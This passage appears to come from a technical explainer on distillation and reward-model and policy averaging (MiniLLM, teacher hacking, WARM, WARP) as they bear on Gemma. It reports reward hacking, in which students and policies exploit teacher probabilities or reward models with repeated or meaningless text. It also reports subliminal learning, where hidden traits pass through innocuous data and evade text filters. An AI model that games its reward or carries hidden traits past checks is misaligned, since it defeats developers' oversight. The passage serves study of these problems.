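The generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence is a compromise. It compares both models with a mixture of the two, m = β · p_T + (1 − β) · p_S:

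JSD(β) = β · KL( p_T ‖ m ) + (1 − β) · KL( p_S ‖ m )

The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence trains the student much as forward KL does when β is near 0, and much as reverse KL does when β is near 1. At β = 0.5, it is 0.033 nats for the first row of the table and can't exceed 0.693 nats however much the teacher's and student's distributions differ, so a single token where they differ sharply can't dominate an update.

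The choice between forward and reverse KL may matter less after long training. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the two reach the same optimum with enough training, so they would differ mainly in the early stages. The Gemma reports don't disclose which divergence Google used in post-training or how long it ran distillation.

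### How much the student gains

Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments on T5, an older family of Google models, using a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. Averaged over the three student sizes, on-policy distillation improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods in summarising news articles, 1.7 times as much in translating English to German and 1.9 times as much in school mathematics. For the smallest student, on-policy training with 5% of the news articles and no human summaries beat ordinary distillation with all the articles and their summaries. In mathematics, once the student wrote more than a quarter of the text, accuracy generally rose with the student's share.

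In these experiments, the student is trained for one task at a time. In a broader test that is more relevant to Gemma, the student learned from 5.36 million examples of 62 kinds of instruction, then took two exams that were not in its training data. Agarwal and colleagues report an improvement of 2 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 1 point on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The student started about 10 and 17 points behind its teacher on these exams, so the advantage for a general assistant looks real but modest.

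No single divergence was best on every task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL in the broad instruction test, perhaps because it makes the student concentrate on the main point of an instruction. Jensen-Shannon variants did best in translation, and forward KL worked well in mathematics. The choice of divergence made little difference when the student always picked its most likely token.

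*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong et al., 2023), published in the same month, describes a related method that uses reverse KL over whole answers. The method is reinforcement learning with a reward based on the teacher's probabilities. The reward for each token in the student's answer is log( p_T / p_S ). The update makes a token more likely if the total reward for it and the tokens after it is high, so the student does get credit for an early word that leads to text with high probability under the teacher.

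In one test, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned from a 13-billion-parameter one using about 12,500 instructions. GPT-4 then scored both models' answers against human-written ones, which were set at 100. The student scored 73.0 after fine-tuning without a teacher, 73.6 after training on teacher-written answers, 73.7 after copying the teacher's probabilities on fixed text, and 76.4 with MiniLLM. The two older forms of distillation barely helped, while MiniLLM closed more than half the gap to the teacher's score of 79.0. Gu and colleagues also tested the supposed cause directly, by measuring the extra error that builds up when a small GPT-2 student continues its own text. This error kept growing as answers got longer with the older methods, but stopped growing after about 150 tokens with MiniLLM.

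They also trained the same GPT-2 student with three teachers, of 340 million, 760 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger teachers produced better students. This was fine-tuning, which used far less text than pre-training, so the Gemma 3 team's result for short pre-training runs may not apply to post-training.

Distillation can also run at the same time as reinforcement learning. Agarwal and colleagues combined the two in one objective, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

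(1 − α) · reward − α · divergence from the teacher

Here the penalty keeps the student close to the teacher instead of to its own starting point. In a test on news summaries, the reward came from a model that checks whether the article supports the summary. Students trained this way wrote more faithful summaries than their teacher, which was twelve times larger. Their summaries also matched the human ones better than those of students kept close to their own starting point. This method is attractive if the teacher is good, because the penalty then pulls the student towards a better model, but it would also pull the student towards the teacher's bad habits. Nothing in Google's reports suggests that it merged the distillation and reinforcement learning stages for Gemma.

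### What a flawed teacher passes on

MiniLLM needed safeguards to stop the student from exploiting the teacher's probabilities, as a policy can exploit a reward model. Without them, Gu and colleagues found that students soon wrote repeated phrases, very short answers or meaningless strings, because the teacher assigned these high probability. The measured divergence from the teacher kept falling even as this happened. One remedy was to sample each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. Another was to correct for length by dividing the reward by the number of tokens still to come. On a measure of overlap with human answers, a small student scored 24.6 with both remedies, 20.4 without the mixture and 14.7 without the length correction.

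Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, looked for the same problem in more ordinary distillation. Three of them, Ramé, Vieillard and Ferret, also worked on WARM or WARP. They name Gemma 2 as one of the models distilled just before reinforcement learning. In their experiment, one language model, the oracle, stands for the truth, much like the gold reward model in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They took prompts from real datasets, had the oracle answer them and trained a teacher on its answers. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher. The proxy metric is the student's distance from the teacher, which training reduces, and the golden metric is its distance from the oracle, which a real developer could never measure.

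They define teacher hacking as when, as training continues, the student moves closer to the teacher but further from the truth. The student then gets better at imitating the teacher's errors and worse at the task. In the simplest example, the student starts out closer to the truth than its teacher is, so imitating the teacher faithfully moves it further from the truth.

Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained on a fixed set of teacher-written answers. A developer could look for its onset in the distance between student and teacher, which at first shrank along a smooth polynomial curve and departed from that curve when hacking emerged. Hacking did not appear when the experimenters generated new answers throughout training, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this protection to the diversity of the data. On-policy distillation already includes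 new answers, since the student writes them as it trains. Developers who can't generate new answers during training can get part of the benefit from a wider range of prompts or a larger fixed set of teacher-written answers.

This seems to contradict MiniLLM, where students exploited the teacher while writing fresh text at every step. The difference is probably that MiniLLM rewards a student for steering towards text to which the teacher assigns too high a probability, such as a phrase repeated forever. A token-by-token loss that treats the text as given only trains the student to match the teacher's predictions at each point in that text.

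Fresh data kept the student from getting worse as training went on, which is reassuring for Gemma, but it can't make a student better than its teacher. A student that matches its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's errors. If Gemma's teacher learned to pad its answers during its own reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation would teach the student to pad too, and this wouldn't count as hacking under the definition above. It is also unclear how much Gemma's supervised fine-tuning relied on fresh text. Google filters the synthetic answers before use, which suggests a fixed set, but it doesn't disclose how many times the student went through them.

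A teacher's probabilities are also an imperfect guide to correctness. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compares the probabilities that teachers assign to correct and incorrect solutions of the same problem. On some tasks, the teacher gave the incorrect solution the higher probability more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size reduced that share by only a few percentage points. On such tasks, on-policy distillation could push a student whose solution is correct so far towards a wrong answer. This is partly why Google's direct checks on mathematics and code in Gemma 3 are useful.

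### Traits that do not show in the text

A student model can learn traits from its teacher that a reader wouldn't notice in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. The experimenters gave a teacher an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answered "cat". The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. Another team later found it in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

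*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A plausible reason is that the numbers carry slight statistical traces of the teacher's parameters, which push a student with nearly the same parameters in nearly the same direction. A student with different parameters would respond to them differently.

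Gemma's teacher is larger than its students, so the two can't share starting weights, and the narrow form of the effect should be weak. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also cites 2026 work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as a general assistant's prompts do. Distillation during pre-training may also have already made a Gemma student more like its teacher than an unrelated model would be, although whether they are similar enough for the narrow effect is a guess.

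A student may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines teachers with a preference for one of 30 colours. Their students often also became more likely to name related colours, and the colours fell into clear clusters. A developer who tested a student only for the teacher's known quirks could therefore miss some of what it had acquired. Filters that read the text, as Gemma's appear to, would also miss these traits, because a list of numbers looks harmless.

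Researchers dispute the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. If that is right, the effect is less of a risk for a company that updates all the weights during distillation. Google doesn't disclose which kind of fine-tuning it used for Gemma.

### When on-policy distillation backfires

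Most of the experiments so far involved short answers, but Gemma 4's thinking mode produces long reasoning, and several studies from 2026 suggest that distillation can damage it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers. They tested it on 90 problems from three mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts at each. Ordinary on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised its accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%, though accuracy fell slightly on one of the competitions. When they showed the same teacher a reference solution to each problem, which should have helped, the student's accuracy dropped to 35.0%. When the teacher was a copy of the student that could see the solution, accuracy dropped to 30.8%.

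Kaur and colleagues favour an explanation based on words like "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which a model working without the solution uses when it checks a step or tries another route. A teacher that can see the solution has no need to reconsider, so it gives these words low probability, and the student learns to avoid them. The student is then less able to detect its own mistakes at test time, when no solution is available. The damage was greatest when the student had room for long reasoning. With short limits on length, the same training often helped because it taught the student to be brief.

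Teachers made by giving the student model a hint became popular in 2026 because they require no larger model. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested whether the gains depend on what the hint contains. They gave the teacher the solution to a different problem and told it that the example was irrelevant to the current one. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off solved 28.5% of the problems from a 2024 competition. After training, it solved 45.0% when the teacher had seen the right solution and 55.8% when the teacher had seen the irrelevant one. The student was evidently learning a way of writing out mathematics. When the teacher saw worked examples from physics, many of the students' answers repeated endlessly.

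Gains from a hinted teacher may also fail to carry over to new problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that an earlier success in programming came from testing models on the problems they had trained on. They split the problems into two sets and compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that here used only a direct check of whether the program worked. For an 8-billion-parameter model, self-distillation raised the score on the training problems by 23.1 points but lowered it on new problems by 2.5, while GRPO raised the score on new problems by 3.7. Two other models showed the same contrast on new problems.

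Adhinarta and colleagues also prove when distillation and reinforcement learning would agree. Take a reward R that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that the teacher's distribution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

where π is the student's current policy. This teacher writes as the student does, except that it favours correct answers. One small step of distillation towards it then points in exactly the same direction as one small step of reinforcement learning on R. The further a real teacher is from this ideal, the less reason there is to expect that imitating it will raise the reward. In the experiments, the updates from self-distillation were poorly aligned with those that would have improved the student on new problems, and they often pointed away from them.

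None of these hinted teachers is known to have been used for Gemma. *Gemma 2* describes its teacher as a larger model that sees only what the student sees, which matches the version that helped in the Kaur experiment.

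## How does averaging reward models make them harder to exploit?

WARM is meant to leave fewer overrated answers for the policy to find during reinforcement learning. Ramé and colleagues published the method in January 2024, after testing it mainly on summaries of Reddit posts with small models from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family. They tested the original method, which Google DeepMind later improved for Gemma 3.

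### Building the averaged model

Ramé and colleagues make one reward model out of M others:

1. Take a language model after SFT and replace its output layer with a linear layer that turns the model's internal features into one score. Train only this new layer and keep the rest frozen, a step known as linear probing.
2. From this starting point, run M separate fine-tunings on the same preference pairs, now updating all the weights. Change the order of the data and vary the hyperparameters slightly from run to run.
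3. Average the M sets of weights, φ₁ to φ_M, in equal shares:

φ_WARM = (1/M) · Σ φᵢ

Reinforcement learning then uses the averaged model exactly as it would use any single reward model.

The averaging depends on linear probing. A scoring layer with random weights makes large errors at first, and correcting them distorts the features the model learned in pre-training. Averaging works only while the runs stay linearly connected, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. Ramé and colleagues therefore start every run with the same probed layer.

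In their main experiment, they trained ten reward models for 10,000 steps each. Each run used a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001 and a dropout rate (the share of activations switched off at random during training) of 5% or 10%. They chose narrow ranges to keep the runs connected.

They then ranked the ten models by accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred summary gets the higher score. "M = 6" means the average of the best six. Adding models from best to worst gave a more accurate average than adding them in random order or from worst to best. The test pairs came from different language models than the training pairs did, so anyone who copies this procedure needs labelled answers from models that didn't supply the training data. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the greedy selection from *Model soups* would do better still, but they didn't try it. *The Energy Loss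 Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which uses WARM as a baseline, also averages six reward models, citing WARM for that number.

### Different enough to help, similar enough to merge

The reward models must differ for averaging to help, but if they are unrelated, their average is useless. Besides data order and hyperparameters, Ramé and colleagues tried varying the starting point. They started different reward models from checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of the model saved during SFT, at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. They call this variant Baklava because its diagram has the diamond shape of the pastry, with paths that leave one pre-trained model, spread out and meet again in the average. It requires no extra SFT training, since the SFT run has to happen anyway. The checkpoints can't come from too early in the run, because a reward model that starts from a poorly trained checkpoint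 is much less accurate.

Averaging several checkpoints from one training run takes less compute than training several reward models, but Ramé and colleagues found that it worked less well. Averaging the checkpoints at 8,000 and 10,000 steps gave lower accuracy than averaging models from two separate runs. Early checkpoints are less accurate, so including them makes the averaged model less accurate, while late checkpoints are so similar that averaging them adds little. The researchers therefore use only the last checkpoint of each run.

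Accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries varied little in this comparison, staying between about 75.8% and 76.5% across all the plotted pairs of models, including Baklava. The average of two models beat both of them, but only by a fraction of a percentage point. If WARM makes a large difference to a policy, slightly higher accuracy on held-out pairs of summaries can't be the whole reason.

### Averaging weights or averaging scores

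WARM and a prediction ensemble both require fine-tuning M reward models, so WARM saves computation only when the models score answers. Over 3,500 reinforcement-learning steps of 128 answers each, one averaged model produces 448,000 scores, while an ensemble of six produces about 2.7 million. Ramé and colleagues used only two models in their ensemble because of the extra computation.

For models that are close together, the two methods should give nearly the same score. Write φ̄ for the average of the weights. A first-order Taylor expansion around it gives each model's score as

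r(x, y; φᵢ) ≈ r(x, y; φ̄) + (φᵢ − φ̄) · ∇r(x, y; φ̄)

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. An ensemble averages the left-hand side over all M models. On the right, the differences φᵢ − φ̄ add up to zero, so the gradient term disappears and only r(x, y; φ̄) remains, which is WARM's score. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between the models. In the experiments, the accuracy curves for weight averaging and ensembling nearly coincided on unfamiliar summaries, as the expansion predicts.

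WARM gets most of the variance reduction that an ensemble would give. Each fine-tuning run produces a reward model with some quirks that depend on the run's data order and settings. The labels keep these quirks small on answers like those in the training data. On unfamiliar answers the quirks can be large, and averaging cancels part of them.

Averaging can cancel errors even when every model is wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two image classifiers trained on black dogs on floors, dotted cows on grass and brown camels on sand. Both recognise the animal's shape, but the first also relies on the background and the second on the fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the second scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but dog scores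 highest in the average, which is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Similarly, if one reward model overrated length and another overrated bullet points, only the first would overrate a long answer without bullet points.

Averaging works only if the models make different mistakes. Lin and colleagues built a digit-recognition test in which 32 coloured patches gave misleading clues. At a moderate shift between training and test data, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% on their own and 78.6% as an ensemble. When the researchers cut the clues to a single colour, the ensemble gained little, because both networks had learned the same clue.

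### A test with a quarter of the labels reversed

If weight averaging only imitated an ensemble, its sole advantage would be cost. To look for another difference, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels in the training data, so that the worse summary counted as the preferred one. They trained pairs of reward models on this data and compared the two ways of combining them on four kinds of test pair. The accuracies below are approximate and come from the pair of models in their main example:

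| Test pairs | Accuracy | Weight averaging compared with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Clearly lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
| New pairs from the same source | 77–78% | The same or slightly higher |
| Summaries from other language models | 71–72% | Higher |

On the swapped pairs, "accuracy" is the rate at which a model reproduces the wrong label, so lower is better. Judging by the models' accuracy on new pairs, a model that had ignored the wrong labels would still reproduce them about 23% of the time. These models did so almost half the time, which means they had memorised many of the mistakes. The ensemble reproduced more of the wrong labels than the averaged model did, and over many pairs of reward models the gap reached several percentage points.

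The averaged model also did a little worse on the training pairs with correct labels, which fits the same explanation, that it had memorised less of the training data overall. Its advantage over the ensemble grew as the test pairs became less like the training data.

That pattern is desirable in reinforcement learning, where the policy's answers keep moving away from the labelled ones. But averaging recovered only a little of the accuracy lost to the swapped labels. With clean labels and the same settings, accuracy on summaries from other models was about 76%, roughly five points higher than with swapped labels. In the main example, averaging two models recovered less than one of those points.

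### Why a memorised mistake fades

Ramé and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model, adapted from Lin and colleagues. Suppose that a correct label y is either 1 or −1 and that an input contains F features. Each feature j has a direction zʲ, and the input's j-th part xʲ is approximately y · zʲ, with a little noise. A run of training either picks up feature j or misses it, which we write as fʲ = 1 or fʲ = 0, and picks it up with probability pⱼ. The model's score multiplies two things that it learned, the selected features and a set of scoring weights ω:

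r(x) = ωᵀ f(x), where f(x) = Σ fʲ xʲ and ω = Σ fʲ zʲ

The features are orthogonal, so products of different features are zero. A feature contributes fʲ · fʲ · y · |zʲ|² to the score, which simplifies to fʲ · y · |zʲ|² because fʲ is 0 or 1.

An ensemble computes this product in every run and then averages the results. Over many runs, fʲ averages pⱼ, so the ensemble's score approaches

y · Σ pⱼ |zʲ|²

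Weight averaging works in the opposite order. It averages the feature selectors, which gives pⱼ, and separately averages the scoring weights, which gives another pⱼ. Only then does it multiply them:

y · Σ pⱼ² |zʲ|²

For example, each training run might learn with probability 0.9 that a summary should mention the main event of the post, and with probability 0.2 memorise an odd phrase from one mislabelled pair as a sign of quality. An ensemble gives these two features weights of 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. Weight averaging squares those weights to 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20. This is because a feature counts only if it is present in both the selector and the scoring weights, and the memorised phrase is usually missing from both.

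The formulas hold for an unlimited number of runs, but the same model is easy to work out for a finite number. If k of M runs learn a feature, an ensemble gives it a weight of k/M and weight averaging gives it (k/M)². With six runs, a phrase that only one run memorised gets 1/6 in the ensemble and 1/36 in the averaged model. If the runs are independent, the expected weight under weight averaging is p² + p(1 − p)/M, which gives these ratios between the two features:

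| Number of models | Ensemble | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 14.6 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 20.3 |

Adding members to an ensemble makes its weights vary less but doesn't change their expected ratio. With weight averaging, adding members improves that ratio, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The argument relies on the strong assumptions that features are at right angles to each other, noise is small, and a run learns each feature completely or not at all. The formula for ω also assumes unlimited training data. This is awkward in an explanation of memorisation, because a model with unlimited data would have no reason to memorise a single mistaken label. Every feature in the model also points towards the correct answer, so the calculation shows how much weight a rare feature gets but not how much harm a misleading one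 does.

Real networks also have many layers. Ramé and colleagues suggest that if similar assumptions held at each of L layers, the weight would be pᴸ. For ten layers, the ratio in the example would be more than three million to one. Such a network would score answers very differently from an ensemble, yet the measured accuracies of the two methods are close. Fine-tuned reward models share most of their features from pre-training, so only a small part of their features can vary between runs. The squared formula is best used to predict the direction of the effect, not its size. The test with swapped labels supports the predicted direction.

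They add that a model with fewer memorised features should have a smoother score, meaning that the score changes less when an answer changes slightly. A policy would then find fewer sudden jumps in reward to exploit, and its training should be more stable. This is plausible, but they base it on earlier theory and do not measure smoothness.

### Shared features can also be misleading

Weight averaging strengthens whatever the runs have in common, and nothing in the mathematics checks whether the common feature is a good one. Lin and colleagues worked this out for two models. Each model learns some reliable features, which always indicate the right class, and some spurious ones, which did so in training but may fail on new data. Let v₁ and v₂ be the numbers of reliable features in the two models, s₁ and s₂ the numbers of spurious ones, and v₁₂ and s₁₂ the numbers that both models learned. If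 q is the probability that a spurious feature stops being informative, accuracy on new data rises with a quantity t:

ensemble: t = [ (1 − q)(s₁ + s₂) + v₁ + v₂ ] / √( s₁ + s₂ + 2s₁₂ )

weight averaging: t = [ (1 − q)(s₁ + s₂ + 2s₁₂) + v₁ + v₂ + 2v₁₂ ] / √( s₁ + s₂ + 14s₁₂ )

If the models share nothing, the two formulas are the same. Sharing reliable features raises t for weight averaging and has no effect on the ensemble. Sharing spurious features lowers t for both in most cases, but the 14 under the square root makes the loss much larger for weight averaging. With five reliable and twenty spurious features in each model and q at 0.9, a single model has a t of 1.57, and the combinations come out as follows:

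| What the two models share | Ensemble | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| All five reliable features | 2.21 | 3.79 |
| All five reliable and ten spurious features | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Ten spurious features only | 1.81 | 1.19 |

In the last row, weight averaging does worse than either model alone. That case is extreme, since two reward models trained on the same pairs would normally share some sound criteria too. The third row is more realistic, and there weight averaging keeps only a slight lead. Its advantage over an ensemble therefore depends on the models sharing sound criteria more than they share shortcuts.

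Lin and colleagues also found that averaging works less well when one model is much more confident than the other, because its larger values dominate. WARM gives every model equal weight in the average, but the models train at learning rates that differ by a factor of ten, so some could influence the final score more than others. Ramé and colleagues don't examine this.

### Choosing the best of many summaries

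The remaining experiments test the effect of optimising against the averaged score. The data come from a collection of 123,000 Reddit posts. Variants of GPT-3 wrote the summaries in the training pairs, and PaLM-L, a large Google model, chose the better one in each pair after reasoning step by step. It was given each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the summary shown first. The reward models were much smaller PaLM-XXS models.

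Ramé and colleagues used two judges. One was PaLM-L again, comparing two summaries at a time. The other was a separate reward model of the next size up, PaLM-XS, whose score they call the control reward. It was right on 80.1% of the unfamiliar pairs and had been pre-trained differently, so it was less likely to share the small models' errors. Neither judge supplied the training reward, and the researchers treated a falling control reward as the sign of reward hacking.

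Ramé and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with N = 8 on 15,000 posts summarized by a PaLM model, and with N up to 1,000 on 1,000 posts summarized by the older T5. Summaries picked by an average of two reward models had a higher control reward than those picked by an ensemble of the same two or by either one alone. Averaging six models raised the control reward further. The gains over the best single model were modest, at less than 0.4 points with clean labels and less than 0.7 with a quarter of the labels swapped, when scores ranged from roughly 3 to 7.

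PaLM-L also preferred the summaries that WARM picked, choosing them over randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. No other way of picking won more than half of its comparisons against the average of six models. On the T5 summaries, the model that ranked second in accuracy picked better summaries than the one that ranked first. This shows how hard it is to choose a single reward model, which developers don't have to do with WARM.

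Ramé and colleagues also followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using the PaLM-XS control model to label the training pairs. WARM again outperformed the ensemble and the single models. The team preferred PaLM-L's labels for the main experiments because training on another reward model's labels changed how much the runs differed from one another.

### Training a policy against the average

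Best-of-N is a mild test because the KL divergence it produces is small, about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.9 nats even for N = 1,000. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, policies drifted by hundreds of nats, far enough to produce text unlike anything the labellers had seen.

The policies were PaLM-XS models trained with a version of REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds an expected value. With a single reward model, the control reward climbed and then collapsed. Averaging two reward models raised the control reward and delayed the collapse. Averaging six worked better than averaging two, and averaging ten kept the control reward high the longest. Ramé and colleagues plot these results as curves, on a scale of about 3 to 11, and give no table of values. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, one, two and six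 models ranked in the same order.

The policy trained on the ensemble of two did surprisingly badly, hacking early and reaching a clearly lower control reward than the policy trained on the weight average of two. The two methods had been almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, so that accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how a reward model will behave when a policy optimises against it. The comparison used only two reward models per method, so it doesn't show how WARM with six would compare with an ensemble of six.

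The best KL penalty for WARM was also weaker than the best one for a single reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. Averaging reward models moved the curve, giving the policy a higher control reward at a given KL, so it was worth letting the policy drift further. A weak penalty was still risky, and at the lowest setting some runs ended with a control reward below zero.

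In the paper's best-known result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps on an average of six reward models had a 79.4% win rate against one trained for 3,000 steps on the most accurate single reward model. The judge was PaLM-L, which had also labelled the training data. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether a policy satisfies the preferences its reward model was supposed to learn, and the gap is large. It is weaker evidence of what people would prefer. Earlier work cited by Ramé and colleagues found that PaLM-L's choices agree with people's about as often as people's agree with each other, but any bias in PaLM-L would have affected both the reward models' training and the judging.

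PaLM-L also preferred the same WARM policy to the SFT model it started from in 99.8% of comparisons, and no other policy in the experiment beat it. The policy trained on an average of ten reward models delayed reward hacking longer but did not reach a higher peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect the peak was no higher because the four extra models were the least accurate of the ten.

This result is hard to apply to Gemma because each reward model in the set-up was smaller than the policy it trained, whereas Gemma 2's was about ten times larger than the policy. A large reward model probably has fewer errors for averaging to remove. The task also involved only short outputs of one kind, while an assistant writes many kinds of text, including poems and programs.

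The only experiment outside summarisation measures accuracy and involves no policy. In the conference version of the paper, Ramé and colleagues trained reward models on conversations that Anthropic had collected to teach assistants to be helpful and harmless. Averages of two models again did at least as well as expected on both kinds of data. Averaging a reward model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness also produced a model that could judge both. A team building an assistant such as Gemma could therefore train a reward model for each goal separately, with no communication between servers, and merge them afterwards. It could add a model trained on newer preferences in the same way.

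### What the method cannot do

Ramé and colleagues say that a prediction ensemble is more flexible than weight averaging in two ways. First, an ensemble can combine reward models with different architectures and pre-training, which probably makes their mistakes more varied. Weight averaging can't combine such models because their weights don't correspond. Second, an ensemble shows how much its models' scores for an answer differ, and a developer can lower the reward when they do. A weight-averaged model gives only one score, so it lacks this measure of uncertainty. The practical loss may be small, because earlier work that Ramé and colleagues cite found that averaging an ensemble's scores often works about as well as methods that use the differences between them.

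They also point out that WARM improves only the reward model and leaves the other difficulties of learning from human feedback as they were.

The most serious limitation is that averaging may not remove errors that all the reward models share. If every model scores summaries mainly by length, the average probably will too. WARM makes shared errors more likely because it requires all the runs to start from the same pre-trained model and learn from the same labels. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about ensembles, whose members often come from one base model and can err together.

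For such biases, Ramé and colleagues suggest other methods, such as penalising features whose connection with the label changes between datasets. Another is to retrain only the final scoring layer, for instance on pairs in which the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. Both require a developer to suspect the bias, or at least to have data in which it does not predict the label. Averaging requires neither, but it removes only the mistakes on which the runs differ.

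## How does WARP average policies during and after reinforcement learning?

Even with a good reward model, an engineer has to decide how far the policy may drift while it is optimized for reward. A strong KL penalty limits the reward, while a weak one makes forgetting and reward hacking more likely. Ramé and colleagues published WARP in June 2024 as a way to get more reward for the same amount of drift, and they describe it as a response to WARM. They tested WARP on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, so their experiments are closer to Google's released models than the WARM experiments, which used small PaLM models.

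### Reward against drift

For comparison, Ramé and colleagues trained policies in the usual way, with the SFT model as a fixed anchor and several values of β, the weight on the KL penalty. With no penalty, the KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. With β at 0.1, the reward levelled off early at about −0.62. With β at 0.01, it got to about −0.46 before levelling off. (The minus signs mean nothing in themselves, since only the gaps between scores matter.)

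They plot these results with KL from the SFT model on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, so better policies lie up and to the left. Suppose policy A has a KL of 20 and a reward of −0.6, B has 60 and −0.4, and C has 60 and −0.5. B is better than C because it has a higher reward at the same KL. The choice between A and B depends on how much drift from the SFT model the engineer will accept. A and B are on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

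A single training run traces a curve on this plot, because reward and KL both tend to grow, and engineers usually stop at a point they like. WARP tries to raise the whole curve. It works in rounds:

1. Make M copies of the starting model θ_init, which in the first round is the SFT model. Give each copy an anchor with the same weights.
2. Train each copy separately for T steps of reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty. After every step, move the copy's anchor slightly towards the policy.
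3. Merge the M policies into one by spherical interpolation.
4. Move θ_init part of the way towards the merged policy.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new θ_init, for I rounds in all.

After the last round, the engineer can interpolate between the weights of the SFT model and those of the final merged policy to choose a balance between reward and drift from the SFT model.

### An anchor that follows the policy

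The anchor is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

θ_ema ← (1 − μ) · θ_ema + μ · θ_policy

With the update rate μ at 0.01, each step sets the anchor to 99% of its old weights plus 1% of the policy's. The contribution of any earlier weights therefore shrinks by 1% per step and halves in about 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). If the policy moves steadily, the anchor roughly matches the policy from 100 steps earlier. By the end of a 9,000-step run, the SFT model makes up less than one part in 10³⁹ of the anchor.

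A fixed anchor limits how far the policy can go, whereas a moving anchor limits how fast it can go. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the dynamics for a reward gradient that changes slowly. Take one direction in weight space, with learning rate α and reward gradient g, and let F measure how sharply the policy's outputs change along that direction. The gap between policy and anchor settles at

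gap = αg / (μ + αβF)

and from then on the policy advances by μ · gap at each step. With a fixed anchor, μ is zero, so the policy comes to rest at a distance of g/(βF). With any positive μ it keeps moving. The gap settles only if αβF is below 2 − μ; above that, the policy swings ever more widely around its anchor.

The effect on the penalty is also visible in the best policy that a given anchor allows:

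π*(y|x) ∝ π_anchor(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If an engineer moved the anchor onto this policy and trained again, the new optimum would be π_anchor(y|x) · exp( 2r(x, y) / β ), up to scaling, where π_anchor is still the original anchor. Halving β with a fixed anchor would give the same policy. WARP's anchor moves gradually, so the penalty starts strict and loosens during training in much the same way. The moving anchor therefore sets no final limit on how far the policy could drift in pursuit of higher reward, given enough steps.

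Ramé and colleagues see a second benefit. Weights averaged over many training steps often predict better than the latest weights, so the penalty pulls the policy towards a slightly better model. In a side experiment, they averaged the weights of policies trained with a fixed anchor, and the averages balanced reward and KL at least as well as the policies themselves.

With β at 0.1, the moving anchor gave more reward at each level of KL than the fixed anchors did. The fixed-anchor run with β at 0.01 kept up with it while the KL was low, then levelled off. Halving μ or doubling β improved the front slightly but slowed training, which fits the formula for the gap. (One passage of the paper gives μ as 0.1, but the rest of it has 0.01 throughout.)

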